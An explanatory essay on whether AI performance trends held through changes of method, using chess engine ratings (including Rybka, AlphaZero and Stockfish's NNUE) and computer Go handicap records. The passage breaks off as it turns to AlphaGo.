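# Whether AI performance trends have survived past changes of method

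## What does it mean for a performance trend to survive a change of method?

AI forecasters often plot the best score that AI systems have reached on some measure each year, find that the points lie close to a straight line, and extend the line to estimate scores a few years ahead. A forecast made this way, with no allowance for changes in how the systems work, is a naive extrapolation. A common objection is that the next systems will work differently, so the trend in past scores is little help in predicting how well they will perform.

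Until the next systems are available to examine, both sides can look at past ones, because researchers have replaced the main method of AI more than once while continuing to score performance. Chess engines, computer Go, image recognition and language models all have performance records that span at least one such change. In each case, anyone can extend the trend from before the change and compare it with the later scores.

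### The trend and the method behind it

The disputed trend is an aggregate trend, which tracks the best score on one measure over time, whichever system achieved it. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds such a series by keeping only the models that scored strictly higher on release than every earlier one. If companies start releasing models more often, these records fall closer together in time and progress can look faster than it is. Epoch AI therefore also ran its analysis on daily values interpolated between records, and reached the same conclusions.

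A paradigm change, or change of method, happens when a new method replaces the main one behind those best scores. In chess, for example, programmers spent decades hand-writing the rules an engine used to judge a position. Later, the strongest engines judged positions with neural networks, which learn from examples. Most progress is ordinary improvement that keeps the same method, such as raising scores with a faster processor, a bigger network of the same design or a better-tuned rule.

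We can tell whether a field has replaced a method or only added one by checking which methods produced the record scores before and after the date in question, and whether the old method still competes. If up-to-date programs of the old kind keep trading the record with the new ones, the field has only added a method. Both checks are based on how the systems were designed, not on the shape of the score trend. If we instead identified changes of method by looking for bends in the trend, it would be circular to conclude that changes of method bend trends.

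The date of a change of method can still be unclear. Epoch AI, for example, separates reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before they answer, from other language models, but that division covers several developments that arrived within a few months of each other.

### Two senses of survival, four outcomes

A trend survives in the loose sense if progress on the measure continued after the method changed. It survives in the strict sense if the line fitted to scores from before the change also predicted the scores after it, within its margin of error.

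Loose survival, meaning some progress after the change, is close to guaranteed by definition, because a new method becomes the main one by setting records. Forecasting a particular score by a particular year requires strict survival, meaning that the old rate of progress holds. Strict survival can also fail because scores rise above the old trend line, which would not support the sceptic's case.

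Testing the strict sense requires withholding the later data when fitting the trend. Epoch AI's study does this with an expanding window. The analysts fit a curve to the scores up to a cutoff, check its predictions against all later scores, then move the cutoff forward by one observation and repeat. Before looking at the results, they chose the error over the six months after each cutoff as their main measure. They were comparing eight candidate curves, but the same procedure can show whether a single old line stayed accurate through a change of method.

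Surviving a change of method means more for a trend that predicted a narrow range of results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the best language models improve by 0.55 units a year on its own scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Over three years, the uncertainty in that rate alone allows any gain between about 1.35 and 2.0 units. A trend fitted to fewer or noisier points would allow a wider range, so nearly any later result could count as survival.

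When the method changes, one of four things can happen to the trend line. It may continue unchanged, which is strict survival. It may make a level jump, rising once above the old line and then continuing at the old rate. The old forecast is then wrong by a constant amount and can still be used once it is moved up by that amount. The line may instead undergo a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of progress, so that the old forecast's error grows every year and no single correction fixes it. A jump and a slope change can also happen together, and Epoch AI fits one curve that allows for both. Finally, the line may end because the measure saturates.

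When scores on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, stop rising, the test may have no room left to show improvement, or the systems may have stopped improving. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined showed saturation. If the top models have similar scores well below that ceiling, the term is stagnation, and a change of method may make scores rise again.

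In practice, it is hard to tell whether a flat trend means that the measure has saturated. Akhtar and colleagues' index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected noise in their scores, and uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. A cluster of models at 40 per cent can therefore receive the same value as a cluster at 95 per cent, so a flat stretch just before a change of method is weak evidence of saturation. Once a measure has saturated, neither sense of survival applies, because the score cannot rise even if the systems improve.

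### Three kinds of scale

Whether a trend looks straight or bent depends on the units on the vertical axis. Three kinds of scale matter for the histories of chess, Go, images and language.

Games use the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

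E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The formula gives 0.5 when d = 0. When d = 200, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. An engine rated 200 Elo points above its predecessor should therefore score about 76 out of 100 in a hundred-game match against it, whether the ratings are 2200 and 2000 or 3400 and 3200. If the top Elo rating rises in a straight line, each year's best program beats the previous year's best by the same expected margin. The formula sets no maximum rating, but games between near-perfect players mostly end in draws, which leaves little room for a rating gap between them.

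Error rates behave differently because they cannot fall below zero. Suppose a program's error rate falls from 32 per cent to 16, then to 8, 4 and 2 in successive years. The program halves its error rate every year, but progress seems to slow when measured in percentage points, because the yearly gain shrinks from 16 points to 2. On a logarithmic scale, each halving covers the same distance, so the series forms a straight line.

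Besides being tidier, the logarithm may better reflect how hard each improvement is. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, a case study by a research group that examines the history of technology for clues about AI, points out that going from 50 per cent wrong to 49 should be easier than halving an error rate of 2 per cent. Both steps are one percentage point, but on the logarithmic scale the halving counts for about 34 times as much. Although that fits the intuition that the last mistakes are the hard ones, it is a judgement about difficulty that data from a short series can seldom confirm.

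Language models have outgrown most single tests, so their long-run trend needs a scale that joins many tests together. This is a latent index: nobody observes the quantity directly, and analysts infer it from scores, much as an examiner might compare pupils who sat different papers. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

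score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 35 more index points to climb from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

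Overlap between tests makes it possible to join them. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1 per cent on a mock version of a mathematics olympiad qualifier. GPT-5 later scored 87 per cent on the mock qualifier and 25 per cent on the harder FrontierMath problems. Together, the three tests cover the full gap in ability between the two models, which no single one of them does.

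The units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a slope on this scale therefore means nothing by itself, but that a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. This assumes that the points are evenly spaced, which depends on the assumed S-shaped curve and the choice of benchmarks. If testers add many benchmarks in areas where the newest models do especially well, the line could steepen for that reason alone. The analysts also refit everything when new results come in, which slightly shifts the scores of old models, so a fair test of strict survival would use the line as forecasters could have drawn it at the time.

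### Years ahead of trend

Elo points, logarithms of error and index points have no common unit, but gains in each can be converted into years of progress and compared that way. The number of years a new score is ahead of trend is the gain since the last score divided by the earlier yearly rate of progress, minus the time that actually passed. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that had been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, until a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took 5 years, so the development is 95 years ahead of trend.

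AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied this measure to ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies as well as to AI. It calls a departure of at least ten but less than a hundred years a "moderate" discontinuity and one of a hundred years or more a "large" one, and uses "substantial" for both. A researcher also judged whether each discontinuity was "robust", meaning a clear break from a well-formed trend, because it is unsurprising when a new point misses a line through sparse and scattered data.

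Ten years is a high threshold for a discontinuity in AI. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 60 per cent and has been rising by 5 points a year. A perfect score the next year would be a gain of 40 points, or eight years of progress in one, which is only seven years ahead of the trend. No result on that benchmark could count as a discontinuity. Chess ratings have no fixed ceiling, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* still reports no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. It does single out a four-year jump in 2008 because the rest of the record was so regular. A trend can therefore pass the ten-year test and still fail the strict one by a wide margin.

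How far a result is ahead of the trend also depends on the choice of scale. AlexNet, the neural network that broke the ImageNet image-labelling record in 2012, was three years ahead when measured by the raw error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal.

### A slope change that looks like nothing much

The years-ahead measure finds jumps, but it can miss a change in slope almost entirely. Suppose the best score on a test rises by 10 points a year for three years, then a new method takes over and the rate doubles to 20 points a year.

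| Year | Best score | Old line, extended | Lead over the old line, in years of old progress | Years ahead, judged from the previous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 140 | 130 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 160 | 140 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 180 | 150 | 3 | 0 |

In year 4 the score gains 20 points, which would have taken two years at the old rate, so it is one year ahead of trend. That is a tenth of the lead it would need for AI Impacts to report it. Later leads are smaller because AI Impacts updates the past rate as it goes. By year 5 the average since the start is 13.3 points a year, so a gain of 20 is only half a year ahead. After two fast points in a row, AI Impacts starts a new trend, here with a rate of 20 points a year. The year 6 score is exactly on that new trend, even though it is further above the old one than before.

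Now suppose the new method had instead brought a level jump, so that the last three scores were 150, 160 and 170. The first of these, in year 4, would be two years ahead of the old trend, twice the lead from the slope change, so the jump would seem the bigger event at that point. The two series are equal in year 5. By year 6 the slope change is 10 points ahead, and its lead is growing.

If scores are yearly and the rate of progress multiplies by k, the first score after the change is k − 1 years ahead of the old trend. A change of slope alone would therefore have to speed progress up elevenfold to produce a ten-year lead. Real accelerations are much milder. Epoch AI estimates that its index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 for other models. A slope change of that size would produce a lead of about 1.3 years after one year.

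Medical and policy researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a new law or treatment altered a trend, and they have a standard equation for it. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, write it as

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − T)D + ε.

Here t is time, T is the date of the interruption, D is 0 before it and 1 after it, and ε is noise. β₁ is the old slope, β₂ the level jump and β₃ the change of slope. The old line, extended past T, estimates what would have happened without the interruption. For the invented series, with the break placed at year 3, the equation gives an old slope of 10, a jump of 0 and a slope change of 10. If the break is placed at year 4, the same scores give the same slopes but a jump of 10, so uncertainty about when a method changed can change the estimated jump.

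In the first year after the break, the equation cannot distinguish a jump from a change in rate. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses during school closures, states that at least two measurements are needed on each side of the break, since one point has no slope. A single score of 140 in year 4 fits a jump of 10 points and a doubled rate equally well.

Two points are the minimum, and longer series can also mislead. Turner and colleagues reanalysed 190 public-health datasets, with a median length of 41 observations, using six statistical methods. Depending on which two methods they compared, the results differed on statistical significance in 4 to 25 per cent of cases. The closest test for AI is a simulation by Ho and colleagues, who generated artificial benchmark scores in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. With moderate noise, and with all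 models speeding up, their method detected the change within two to three months. It also detected an acceleration in an average of 38 per cent of the runs that contained none.

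## Did chess ratings keep their pace when engines changed?

Chess engines have an unusually long and consistent record. From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played leading programs against one another over thousands of games and published their Elo ratings. The top year-end rating rose from 1631 to 3586. Engines switched from hand-written rules to neural networks in the last few of those years.

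### How a classical engine chooses a move

A classical engine searches through possible moves and judges positions with a formula that programmers wrote by hand. As Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the formula counts material in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. The formula then adjusts the total for features such as advanced pawns, piece mobility and king safety.

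The formula is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the engine looks ahead. It assumes that each player will play their best move, and works back from the positions at the end of each line to choose its next move. With 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking six moves ahead (three by each player) produces about 1.8 billion lines.

Alpha-beta pruning shortens this search without changing its result. Suppose the engine has calculated that move A leaves it slightly ahead, and is now searching move B. If the first reply to B wins a knight for the opponent, B is worse than A, and the engine can skip all the other replies. If the engine tries the best moves first, the number of lines it has to search falls to about the square root of the full number, or about 43,000 in this example.

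Later programmers made their engines search deeper by taking risks. Late move reductions cut the search depth for moves that looked poor in an earlier, shallower search. Null-move pruning lets the losing side move twice in a row and drops the line if that side is still losing. Regan credits these two techniques with much of the progress in chess software. With pruning alone, the engine follows about six moves at each step, and late move reductions can bring that below two.

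### Changes before neural networks

The earliest programs considered only the moves that hand-written rules marked as plausible. In the 1970s, faster computers made it practical to search every legal move to a fixed depth. This full-width search became standard after David Slate and Larry Atkin adopted it in their program Chess 4.0 in 1973.

Nobody can say with much confidence whether that change altered the trend, because the SSDF list did not yet exist. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites a 1994 chart by L. Stephen Coles in which the best programs gain about 40 points a year from 1960. But *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) found no sources for the early ratings in Coles's chart or in a similar one by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

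In the 1980s and 1990s the strongest programs, from Ken Thompson's Belle to IBM's Deep Blue, used special-purpose hardware to run a classical search much faster. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Forecasters still struggled to predict how strong these machines would be. Thompson had found that each extra level of search added about 200 points, with smaller gains beyond the seventh level. Regan recounts that two research teams disagreed in 1990 about the value of deeper search. Hans Berliner and colleagues thought that depth alone would not produce a world-class program in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, whose machine later became Deep Blue, projected a rating of 3400 for a search of 14 or 15 levels.

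Deep Blue's rating fell between the two forecasts. Moravec put its rating at 2700 to 2750 with a search of 13 levels. Even if two more levels had each added the full 200 points, Hsu's projection would have been at least 250 points too high. Hsu's team extrapolated from search depth instead of calendar time, but they made a mistake that trend forecasters can also make, which was to assume that each step would improve the rating as much as the last.

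Deep Blue, the strongest chess computer of its time, never appeared on the SSDF list. The list's leader in 1997 was a home-computer program rated 2418. The SSDF trend therefore describes progress on ordinary machines.

### The jump of 2008

A straight line through the ratings of the SSDF's year-end leaders from 1984 to 2007 rises by 53 points a year, and most of the ratings lie within about 50 points of it. Extended to 2008, the line gives 3026, but that year's leader, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3238, which was 303 points above the previous year's best. AI Impacts singled out this jump, which put the leader about four years ahead of the line.

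Rybka was a classical engine, with alpha-beta search and a hand-written evaluation, so the largest jump on the list came without a change of method. Part of the jump came from new test computers, which the SSDF adopted in the same year. They had processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. According to Grace, the average program on the list gained 120 points from the switch, which leaves about 180 for Rybka 3.

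Analysts disagree about how much of the remainder was real. Hippke, in a comment under *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), calls the jump an artefact of the SSDF list and says that similar lists do not have it. Grace found large jumps at about the same time on two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, neither of which had changed its hardware. In *Computer chess progress over the last 20 years!*, a forum user, fierz, compared only single-processor versions and found a gain of 85 points from Rybka 2 to Rybka 3. Better use of several processors might explain why the top ratings rose more than that, but none of the three tested this.

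The jump did not last. Five years later the SSDF leader was rated 3241, only three points above Deep Rybka 3, while the old trend line had reached 3292. Raising the forecast in 2008 to allow for a permanent jump would have made it less accurate by 2013. Some of the flat stretch is probably due to which engines the SSDF tested. Houdini, the strongest engine in fierz's list from 2011 to 2013, never led the SSDF list.

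### Faster computers or better programs?

The SSDF trend combines hardware and software progress, since its testers bought faster computers as programmers wrote better engines. Grace estimates that hardware accounted for about half of the gains over four decades, but calls the estimates very noisy. During periods when the SSDF's top-rated engines ran on one type of machine, the top rating usually rose more slowly than the average of 53 points a year. It gained 38 points a year from 2001 to 2007, 16 a year from 2008 to 2016, and 43 a year from 2017 to 2021.

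To measure gains from software alone over a longer period, fierz joined ratings from the SSDF and CCRL and adjusted the older ones for slower computers. The best engine rose from 2524 in 1997 to 3267 in 2015, a gain of nearly 750 points in 18 years, or 41 a year. Another forum user, Joost Buijs, objected that one or two shared engines are too few to link separate lists, and that the 1997 rating seemed to lack the hardware adjustment of 112 points. Adding it would reduce the gain to about 35 points a year. Buijs guessed that the total gain was at most 450 points, or 25 a year. Even by this lowest estimate, programs became much stronger on unchanged machines.

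Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, separated hardware gains from software gains by comparing two versions of the open-source engine Stockfish, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. A good desktop processor became about eight times as fast between those years. Eight times as much computation raised the old version's rating by 189 points, but it needed about 32 times as much to match the new version.

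The 189 points from hardware explain half of the total gain on CCRL's list, where many different engines play one another and version 13 was 379 points stronger. They explain 30 per cent of the gain in Stockfish's tests against its own earlier versions, where version 13 was 631 points stronger. All of Hippke's games were fast, and slower games might give a different split.

How much a faster computer helps also depends on how strong the engine already is. In another of Hippke's experiments, halving the computation available to Stockfish 8 lowered its rating by only 14 points at first, but after many halvings, one more lowered it by 335. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, adds that programmers design new engines for new computers, so tests on modern machines include software gains that would have been useless on old ones. He proposed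 testing old and new engines on both kinds of hardware to separate the contributions of software and hardware.

### AlphaZero's learned evaluation

In December 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had no hand-written evaluation. Its neural network learned to judge positions and suggest moves by playing against itself. AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search instead of alpha-beta. This method came from computer Go and concentrates on the most promising lines. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

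In a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. Its score was therefore 64 per cent, and the Elo formula, solved for the rating difference, gives

d = 400 × log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 100 points.

In a longer match, which DeepMind published a year later, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. That is a score of 57.45 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 52 rating points.

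The SSDF list usually rises 53 points a year, so the first result equals about 1.9 years of progress and the second about one. Stockfish 8 was 13 months old when DeepMind announced the first match, so AlphaZero was at most about 0.8 years ahead of the trend based on the first result, and not ahead based on the second.

Critics argued that even the first result made AlphaZero look stronger than it was. It ran on four of Google's specialised neural-network chips, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. Stockfish also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute for each move, so it could not save time for difficult decisions. In the longer match, DeepMind gave Stockfish 32 gigabytes and normal time limits, which may be why the gap halved, but AlphaZero still ran on specialised chips.

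The SSDF could not test AlphaZero, because DeepMind never released it. AI Impacts read its rating from a small chart in DeepMind's paper as just below 3500. Extending a line through the top SSDF ratings up to 2016 gives 3515 for 2017. The two figures can't be compared precisely, because the chart's labels are unclear and its ratings come from a different set of games. Still, their closeness suggests that the new method performed roughly as well as the earlier trend predicted.

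### A neural network inside the old search

Stockfish's developers added a neural evaluation on 6 August 2020 but kept their alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes a network that programmers first used in shogi, or Japanese chess. The developers trained it on the engine's evaluations of millions of positions. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". A move changes only a few squares, so the engine can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

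The network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could search each second, but its more accurate evaluations more than made up for the loss. The Chessprogramming wiki reports a gain of at least 80 Elo points in the developers' own tests. Copeland gives a figure of 100 in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. The thread *SPCC* reports a 112-point lead over Stockfish 11 in a July 2020 test, and Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts the finished version 130 points ahead of its predecessor.

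Most of these estimates compare Stockfish with itself, so we should convert them into years using Stockfish's progress against itself, which was 631 points in about eight years, or 79 a year. At that rate, the gain from NNUE equalled between 1.0 and 1.6 years of ordinary progress. Using the SSDF's 53 points a year instead would make the gain look about 50% larger.

The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive Stockfish versions on one scale at three speeds of play. The table uses the rate of progress from version 9 to version 11 as the earlier trend. Version 12, the first full release with NNUE, came out seven and a half months after version 11.

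| Speed of play | Points a year before NNUE (versions 9 to 11) | Gain from version 11 to 12 | Years ahead of trend | Points a year afterwards (versions 12 to 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short games | 38 | 168 | 3.8 | 42 |
| Long games | 48 | 105 | 1.6 | 26 |
| Very long games | 22 | 90 | 3.5 | 25 |

In short and very long games, the figures are consistent with a sudden gain followed by a return to roughly the old rate of progress. In long games, progress slowed by almost half. The earlier trend is uncertain because it depends on three versions released over two years, and in very long games version 10 scored slightly below version 9. Still, one poster in the *SPCC* thread reached a similar figure in 2020, guessing that the classical version would need about three years to catch up.

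The averages after version 12 combine a little over a year of fast progress with a slower period that followed. In short games, Stockfish gained another 122 points by October 2021, as its developers improved the new evaluation, and then only about 25 points a year up to January 2026.

Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Judged by which methods still produce record scores, this counts as a change of method in evaluation, but not in search.

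On the SSDF list, however, the change barely shows. The top rating was 3558 in July 2020 and 3573 at the end of the year, after the SSDF had tested Stockfish 12. It rose 44 points over the whole year, slightly below average, and only 13 points over the next three years. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero and running on a graphics card, led the list in 2022 and 2023, after which the SSDF closed it.

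### Ratings at the top of the scale

Chess ratings now understate differences between the best engines, because those engines draw most of their games. CCRL (2026), a volunteer testing group, reported in May that the ten strongest engines on its list for fast games drew 75 to 90 per cent of the time.

Regan shows how draws can limit ratings. Suppose today's best engine could draw 75 per cent of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest. It would score 37.5 per cent, so the perfect player could be rated at most 89 points higher than the engine based on those games. If the engine drew 90 per cent, the limit would be 35 points.

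Testers can reduce the number of draws by changing the starting position, which widens the gaps between engines. On CCRL's ordinary fast list, Stockfish 17.1 is 29 points above the engine Dragon 3.3. In a variant that shuffles each side's back-row pieces separately, the gap between the same two versions is 128 points (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). The lists also differ in time limits and opponents, but the fourfold difference suggests that the ordinary starting position greatly reduces the measured size of Stockfish's advantage.

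The choice of scoring method has a similar effect. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reports a match between a September 2026 build of Stockfish and version 15. The newer build won 223 games, lost 43 and drew 234, a lead of 131 Elo points by the usual formula. The engines played each opening twice, swapping colours. Counting each pair of games as a single win, draw or loss raises the lead to 307 points. Both figures are correct, but only the first can be compared with an older trend in ordinary Elo.

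Self-testing, by contrast, inflates rating gains. Stockfish gained 631 points in self-play but only 379 on CCRL's list, so a forecaster who used its own tests would have overestimated its gain against other engines by two-thirds. A likely reason is that versions of one program play alike in many ways, so the newer one repeatedly benefits from the same small improvement, which helps less often against other engines.

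These effects make it hard to say how fast engines are improving now:

- On CCRL's fast list, Stockfish rose from 3745 for version 14 to 3792 for version 17.1, or about 13 points a year between their releases in July 2021 and March 2025.
- Pohl (2026), who uses deliberately unbalanced openings to produce more wins, puts Stockfish 19 of September 2026 94 points above version 16 of June 2023. That is about 30 points a year, even though 63 per cent of the games in Pohl's tests were still draws.
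- Stockfish's developers report larger gains over the same period: up to 46 points for Stockfish 17, up to 46 for Stockfish 18 and up to 44 for Stockfish 19. Together these come to about 43 points a year.

Over a longer period, progress on fixed hardware looks steadier. CCRL rates Rybka 4.1, from about 2011, at 3212, which is 580 points below Stockfish 17.1. That is a gain of 41 points a year, the same as fierz's estimate for 1997 to 2015. Rybka ran on four processors and Stockfish on eight, and adjusting for that lowers the rate to between 37 and 39 points a year. The fast gains after NNUE seem to have roughly offset the slower years that followed.

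### How far the old line missed

The SSDF list allows one more test of naive extrapolation, using only the ratings available before each event. The table extends two straight lines, one fitted to the year-end leaders' ratings up to 2007, before Rybka 3, and the other to those up to 2019, before NNUE. The margins are 95 per cent prediction intervals, which are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if each year's error were independent, even though the same engine often led for several years.

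| Event and year checked | Forecast | Margin | Actual leader | Miss in points | Miss in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 3 and new computers, 2008 | 3026 | ±100 | 3238 | +212 | 4.0 ahead |
| Five years later, 2013 | 3292 | ±105 | 3241 | −51 | 1.0 behind |
| NNUE, 2020 | 3647 | ±145 | 3573 | −74 | 1.4 behind |
| Three years later, 2023 | 3804 | ±150 | 3586 | −218 | 4.2 behind |

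The trend survived in the strict sense in the year NNUE arrived, with the top rating below the trend line. The forecast had failed by 2023, when the top rating had almost stopped rising. Some of that miss is because draws compress ratings. In the Computer Chess Index's very long games, Stockfish gained 91 points between version 12 in 2020 and version 16 in 2023, while the SSDF's top rating rose by 13. Even if the SSDF's top rating had risen by 91 points, the forecast would still have been about 140 points too high, or 2.7 years of progress.

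## Did computer Go stay on its trend through two changes of method?

Computer Go changed its main method twice in about ten years. From 2006, programmers replaced hand-written evaluation with a search that scores positions by playing out thousands of semi-random games. In 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks, and within two years it had beaten the best human players.

The record is patchier than the one for chess. It consists mostly of ranks on KGS, an online Go server, and of handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, and a difference of one rank is worth about one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate dan scale, with smaller steps and 9 dan at the top.

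### Why the chess method failed

The chess recipe of deep search plus a hand-written evaluation also produced champions at checkers and Othello, but not at Go, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* One reason is that Go is a larger game. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 80, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016).

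The size of the search only partly explains the failure, because judging the positions a search reaches is harder than searching. Looking six moves ahead in Go produces about 240 trillion lines of play, but alpha-beta pruning can in the best case reduce these to about 16 million, which a fast computer can handle.

A formula for evaluating a chess position can start by counting pieces. In Go, all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group can avoid capture. That may depend on distant stones and on moves far in the future. Even experts often struggle to explain why a position is good, so programmers had no reliable rules to write down.

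### Monte Carlo tree search

A finished game of Go, unlike an unfinished one, is easy to score. Monte Carlo tree search makes use of this by playing a position out to the end many times and counting how often each side wins. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, published an early version in 2006, and so did Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári. Before each move, the program repeats four steps thousands of times:

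1. It starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not explored.
2. It adds that position to its tree of explored positions.
3. It plays the rest of the game with fast, partly random moves. This is called a rollout.
4. It records the win or loss for every move on the path it followed.

When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

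In the first step, the program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of wins that followed, N is the number of visits to the position, and c sets how much the program explores.

Suppose a program has visited a position 100 times. Move A has won 40 of 60 rollouts, move B 18 of 30 and move C 5 of 10. With c = 0.5, the three moves score 0.81, 0.80 and 0.84, so the program tries C next, although C has the lowest win rate. If C then loses, its score falls to 0.78 and the program goes back to A. Over many repetitions, it tries the best moves most often without permanently ruling out the others.

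### A stone a year, in bursts

Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, according to Grace, whose data end in 2013. That average spans the change to Monte Carlo methods, so we can't tell from it whether the earlier trend survived. We need results from before 2006 to judge that, and the best ones come from a prize that Taiwan's Ing Foundation offered.

Each year, the foundation's champion program played three trainee professionals, who were about as strong as an amateur 6 dan. According to computer-go.info, which lists games between humans and programs, programs won this challenge with a handicap of 17 stones in 1991, 15 and 13 in 1995, and 11 in 1997. They then lost all nine games at nine stones between 1998 and 2000.

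A forecast made in 1997 from the wins alone would have found a gain of six stones in six years and predicted an even match in 2008. A forecast made in 2000 could also have taken the defeats into account. In 1991 the champion program won with 17 stones and lost with 15, so its true level was about 16. By 2000 the level was about 10, a gain of two-thirds of a stone a year, which would give an even match in 2015.

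Programs reached about that level in 2014 and 2015. Yoji Ojima's program Zen won an even game against an amateur of about 6 dan in March 2014, and beat another 6 dan by two games to one in 2015. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015. So the slower line was about right, despite a complete change of method, and the faster one was at least six years too early. With so few matches, nobody in 2000 could have been confident about which line to use.

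Progress in between was uneven. The table lists the first wins over professionals at each handicap in computer-go.info's records, leaving out AlphaGo and the eight-stone level.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 stones |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 stones |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | 6 stones |
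| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2016 | Zen | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan | 3 stones |
| June 2016 | Zen | Yoko Takemiya, 6 dan | 2 stones |
| November 2016 | Zen | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | None (won one game of three) |

The handicap fell by five stones in the three and a half years to March 2012, or about 1.4 stones a year, and then stayed at four stones for four years. Programs won at four stones in 2013, 2014 and 2015, but Crazy Stone lost to Cho at three stones in March 2015.

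Server ranks followed a similar path. Zen was the first program to hold 3 dan on KGS, in August 2010, and had reached 5 dan by June 2011, according to the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011). The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* lists Zen at 6 dan in 2012. Silver and colleagues give the same rank for Zen and Crazy Stone in their 2015 tests.

All of these figures are rough. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that the programs ran on very different hardware and that their opponents' ranks came from several rating systems. Still, the ranks and the handicaps both show rapid improvement followed by a stall.

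The limits of rollouts may explain the stall. Silver and colleagues note that judging positions by rollouts is often inaccurate. More computation also brought smaller and smaller gains. In the experiments Grace collected, doubling it added roughly 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and less for stronger programs.

### AlphaGo's two networks

Researchers were trying neural networks before AlphaGo. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained one to predict the moves of human professionals. Without any search, it beat GNU Go, an older program, in 86 per cent of games, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Such networks were still much weaker than the best programs. A similar one won only 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program ranked at 2 dan.

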